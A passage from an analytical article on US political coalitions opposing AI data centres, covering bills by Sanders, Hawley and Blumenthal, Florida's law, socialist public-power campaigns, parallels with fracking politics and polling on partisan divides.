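|---|---|---|---|
| Protect other customers' bills | Yes | Yes | Yes, though they differ on how strictly |
| Let communities refuse | Yes | Yes, through zoning | Yes, until a community wants to accept |
| End subsidies | Yes | Not covered | Yes: candidates of both parties promised this in Texas |
| Reveal deals with officials | Yes, in quarterly reports | Companies can ask for 12 months of secrecy | Yes: Pennsylvania's House passed a ban on NDAs with 171 votes |
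| Check AI models before release | Yes | Not covered | Possibly |
| Prevent climate damage | Yes | Not covered | Unlikely |
| Require union standards | Yes | Not covered | Unlikely |
| Halt construction nationwide | Yes | No | Many voters would, but few Republican politicians |

The Republican senator Josh Hawley is closer to Sanders than the party labels suggest. His GRID Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make new data centres pass a test of their effect on other customers' prices before connecting to the grid. The two senators also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, which would stop companies from releasing the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Hawley hasn't joined the call for a moratorium, but a strict version of the price test might stop many projects anyway.

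HumansFirst, the conservative group behind the July protests, wants an "America First" AI policy and more say for ordinary people over data centres. Its chair, Amy Kremer, opposes moratoriums. This fits the group's talk of liberty, because a national moratorium would apply even to counties that wanted a data centre.

### Where they have already voted together

Both parties have supported Florida's approach. The House passed the final bill by 92 votes to 16 and the Senate by 31 to 6, according to the Florida Senate (2026). Each total is higher than the number of Republicans in the chamber, so at least a few Democrats must have voted for it. The final bill was weaker than an earlier version, which had included the ban on NDAs. WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026) reports that DeSantis called the law "watered down" but also "a pretty strong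 first step".

The widest agreement in Congress so far was on a bill that would have changed very little. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs* (Merino, 2026) described its aim as making data centres cover their energy costs. But it would only have required states to consider standards for dividing those costs, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless".

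Democrats preferred the GRID Savings Act, which would make data centres of 150 megawatts or more pay the grid costs they cause. A 100-megawatt centre, which the industry would call hyperscale, would be exempt from the Act but would have to follow Florida's rules and pass Hawley's test.

Costs are easier to agree on than the environment. Grist cites a Data Center Watch report in which Republican officials tended to raise tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats concentrated on environmental effects and resource use. But in Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024, conservatives fighting Kevin O'Leary's Stratos project objected to its tax breaks and also feared for the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

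Support for local control may depend on what the locals decide. In April the city commission in Fort Meade, Florida, approved a 4.4 million-square-foot data centre on an old phosphate mine. DeSantis's commerce secretary, Alex Kelly, called the project "fundamentally flawed", WUSF reported. Sanders's bill would also limit local control, because communities could approve data centres only after Washington had lifted the moratorium.

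### The socialist alternative

Some on the left want to change who owns the electricity system. Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026) describes how the Tucson chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America came to this view while fighting the Project Blue data centre. About a thousand people came to one public meeting in summer 2025, and the city refused to annex the site. "We really thought we had won," said Lee Ziesche, the chapter's co-chair. But the developer switched from water to air cooling and carried on.

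Tucson owned its water supply but not its electricity, and a data centre can do without water much more easily than without power. The socialists therefore began a campaign for public power, in which the public rather than private shareholders would own the electric utility. Voters could then replace managers who agreed to serve a data centre. A developer could still try to build its own gas plant, as many already plan to do.

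Conservatives can accept public power. Nebraska usually votes Republican, yet publicly owned utilities and cooperatives supply its electricity. Public ownership didn't prevent a fight over data centres in Murdock, however, and a public utility may want a large new customer as much as a private utility does.

The larger difficulty is that socialists hope the campaign will win support for their wider aims. Ziesche said the fight had "broadened the base of people who believe in public power and potentially socialist solutions". A Republican who came to a meeting about water may not want to join that base. Jacobin argues that socialists can lead because, unlike both main parties, they don't depend on large donors. But the successes it lists, such as Melat Kiros's victory in Denver, were in Democratic primaries, so they are weak evidence that Republicans would follow socialists.

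Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control. A farmer who wants to keep a data centre off the next field has no use for that leverage once the developer has gone. Strict rules on utility bills, water and zoning could therefore satisfy many conservatives but leave most of the left's aims unmet, and this partial success would break up the alliance.

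### Quarrels inside each camp

Activists on both sides worry that somebody else will take over the movement. Kremer has accused others of trying to hijack it. She has some reason for concern, since left-wing supporters of moratoriums joined the protests her group had called. Some on the left fear that the far right is using a popular cause to gain respectability. Opponents in Ohio largely avoided this problem by campaigning for narrow ballot measures, because people can vote to ban data centres above 25 megawatts without appearing at events with the other side.

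Sanders's bill would also widen the split between environmentalists and the building unions. Jacobin reported in August that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers had urged its members in May to lobby Congress against any ban. About 700 union members were already working on the Saline Township data centre in Michigan. The bill would make them stop at once, and its promised union standards would apply only when building resumed. Jacobin suggests the unions could instead use public opposition to bargain with AI companies over safety, job protection and a share of the profits. Such bargaining would be easier to combine with strict conditions on data centres than with a halt.

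People on the left also disagree about why AI is dangerous. Sanders's bill quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Many on the left dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype", criticism that helps Big Tech by exaggerating how powerful its products are. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) defends Sanders against this charge. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype can still oppose data centres, but has less reason to make building them conditional on federal approval of AI models.

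On the right, the main conflict is between Trump and some of his voters. Brendan Steinhauser, who used to work on Republican campaigns, said in January that Republican voters and activists were closer to DeSantis than to David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser (Michigan Public's *People are protesting AI data centers, and it's scrambling political lines* (2026)). Steinhauser now runs a group that wants more safeguards on AI, so he has an interest in saying this, but most polls do show that a majority of Republicans oppose a local data centre. Trump has more influence over Republican politicians. In Florida, the House rewrote DeSantis's bill after talking with the White House, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026).

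### How a local dispute becomes a party issue

Most people don't have time to study zoning or electricity rates. When their party's leaders say little about an issue, people judge it by what they see nearby and what their neighbours tell them. Once the two parties' leaders take opposite sides, people can use their party's position as a shortcut. Those who follow politics closely usually learn that position first. Candidates then have to adopt it to win primaries, and local officials who disagree begin to look disloyal.

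In a 2017 experiment, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. On average, both groups moved towards the position they were told he held.

Megan Mullin, a professor of public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles, expects the same pressure on data centres. She told Grist that when an issue attracts broad political attention, "the forces of partisanship tend to overwhelm everything else". But Trump has loudly supported data centres for more than a year and has not persuaded most Republicans to accept one nearby. People rely less on a leader's opinion when they expect to see the effects in their own bills or from their own windows. His support may have influenced Democrats more, as they were much less favourable in POLITICO's January poll when the question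 mentioned him.

The parties can therefore move apart without any Republican becoming more supportive of data centres. If opposition rose from 70% to 90% among Democrats but stayed at 55% among Republicans, the gap would more than double, yet a county board would face as many Republican opponents as before. The change would have more effect on who leads the opposition, because Democrats would supply most of the activists and candidates, and Republicans might begin to feel out of place at meetings.

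### The warning from fracking

Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch saw a similar alliance when he worked on the campaign to ban fracking in New York. Fracking extracts gas by forcing liquid into underground rock, and rural residents worried about their water, noise and heavy industry, as they do now about data centres. "A lot of Republicans were really up in arms about it in the beginning," he told Grist. New York banned fracking in 2014, and Beauchamp expected other states to follow. But the gas industry and Republican politicians portrayed the campaign as an environmentalist attack on energy and jobs, and only five states now have a ban.

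National polls only partly fit this account. In September 2012, Hilary Boudet and colleagues found that 58% of Americans were undecided about fracking or didn't know enough to have an opinion, while 22% supported it and 20% opposed it. In March 2015, Gallup found that about two-thirds of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats were in favour. A year later Republican support had fallen to 55%, and the gap between the parties had narrowed. The surveys asked different questions, and conservatives were already more favourable in 2012. The figures therefore suggest that many people took sides as they learned about fracking, rather than that many Republican opponents changed their minds.

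About 30% of people gave a neutral answer on data centres in Annenberg's survey early in 2026, about half the share who were undecided about fracking. In Gallup's March poll, which offered no neutral answer, the party gap in opposition was 12 points. Party leaders have fewer undecided people to win over than they did on fracking, and would have to persuade many Republicans to drop an opinion they already hold.

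Fracking also benefited more people in the countryside than data centres do. A landowner with mineral rights could receive royalties for years, and cheap gas lowered heating bills even far from the wells. A farmer who sells land for a data centre gets a single payment, and the neighbours usually get nothing directly. The gas industry was a long-standing ally of the Republican Party, whereas many conservatives still regard technology companies as liberal.

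In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, a university city in a Republican county, banned fracking with about 59% of the vote. Within six months, Governor Greg Abbott signed a state law overriding such bans. But in 2026, Abbott responded to anger about data centres by pausing new grid approvals.

The similarities with fracking are still a reason for caution. In both cases, unions defend the construction jobs and climate change divides the opponents. Kamala Harris promised to ban fracking during the 2019 primary campaign, and Trump was still attacking her for it in 2024. A Democrat who supports a national moratorium on data centres now could face similar attacks if AI brings the growth its supporters expect.

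An alliance can achieve something without lasting for ever. New York's statewide fracking ban has survived for more than a decade after fracking became a party issue, while Denton's city ban was gone within months. Opponents of data centres may therefore gain more from putting protections into state law soon than from trying to stay united for years.

### What the parties have done since November

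Democrats moved first. Leading and newly elected House Democrats called on 17 November for Congress to pass the Sanders moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Jim McGovern of Massachusetts said it was time for Americans "from across the political spectrum" to demand one. But the members and members-elect who joined the call were all Democrats, and it was hosted by Food & Water Watch, whose political arm had endorsed candidates in the elections. One speaker, Will Lawrence of Michigan, was among the candidates Jacobin had praised in September.

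The proposal has gained support quickly. In July, *E&E News* reported that it had few supporters in Congress (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Later that month, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened a nationwide halt if his party won the House and the industry didn't accept guard rails (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Pallone is now in line to lead the committee. Its Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, still firmly opposed a pause after the elections (Patteson and Merino, 2026, *Daily on Energy*).

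A moratorium can't become law without support from many more Republicans. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted for the bill, they would need six Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override the veto. A narrower bill on electricity prices has a better chance, since Hawley already supports one and almost the whole House voted for another.

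The election may have made Republican partners harder to find. Abbott had paused grid approvals and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had sponsored a bill to protect households from grid costs, but both lost. Other Republicans could conclude that siding with opponents of data centres won't help them win elections. Republicans who survived the Democratic landslide also tend to represent safe areas, where they have more to fear from Trump in a primary than from a Democrat. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo argue that public concern gives Democrats an electoral reason to put AI regulation on their agenda. But if Democrats keep using the issue against Republicans, they may drive away the votes they need to pass anything.

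Some on the left have given up on Congress for now. Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) argues that states and cities should act first and build towards national regulation, for example by making technology companies bear the social costs of their investments. It also argues that the left could turn voters' separate fears into a single criticism of how AI companies grow. Conservatives could support the first idea more easily than the second.

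Democratic governors have been more cautious than the House members. The governors of Virginia and New Jersey announced stricter rules for data centres rather than bans. Tim Profeta of Duke University told Edwards that he expected new Democratic leaders to look for ways to allow "responsible development", perhaps after a pause. Such policies are closer to Florida's law than to Sanders's bill.

### Has opinion begun to divide?

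Polls differ on whether the party gap is growing. POLITICO found that it had widened sharply by July, while Change Research found that it had changed little up to April. In the CBS exit poll in November, most Republicans still opposed a data centre in their area.

There is no sign yet of a large Republican swing towards data centres since the summer. In Rasmussen's polls, opposition to a local data centre among all likely voters rose from 52% in July to 57% in mid-November. If Republicans were a third of those voters and their opposition had fallen by ten points, opposition among everyone else would have had to rise by more than 12 points to produce that total. This is possible but would be a very large change in four months.

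In a survey Grist reported in June, 53% of conservative Republicans opposed data centres in their area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate communication programme, wasn't sure he had ever seen conservative Republicans closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were. Conservative Republicans are usually among the first to adopt their party's position, so if the issue is becoming partisan in the usual way, their opposition should fall before that of moderates. The June figures came before Trump's August campaign for data centres, so repeating the survey could show whether that has started.
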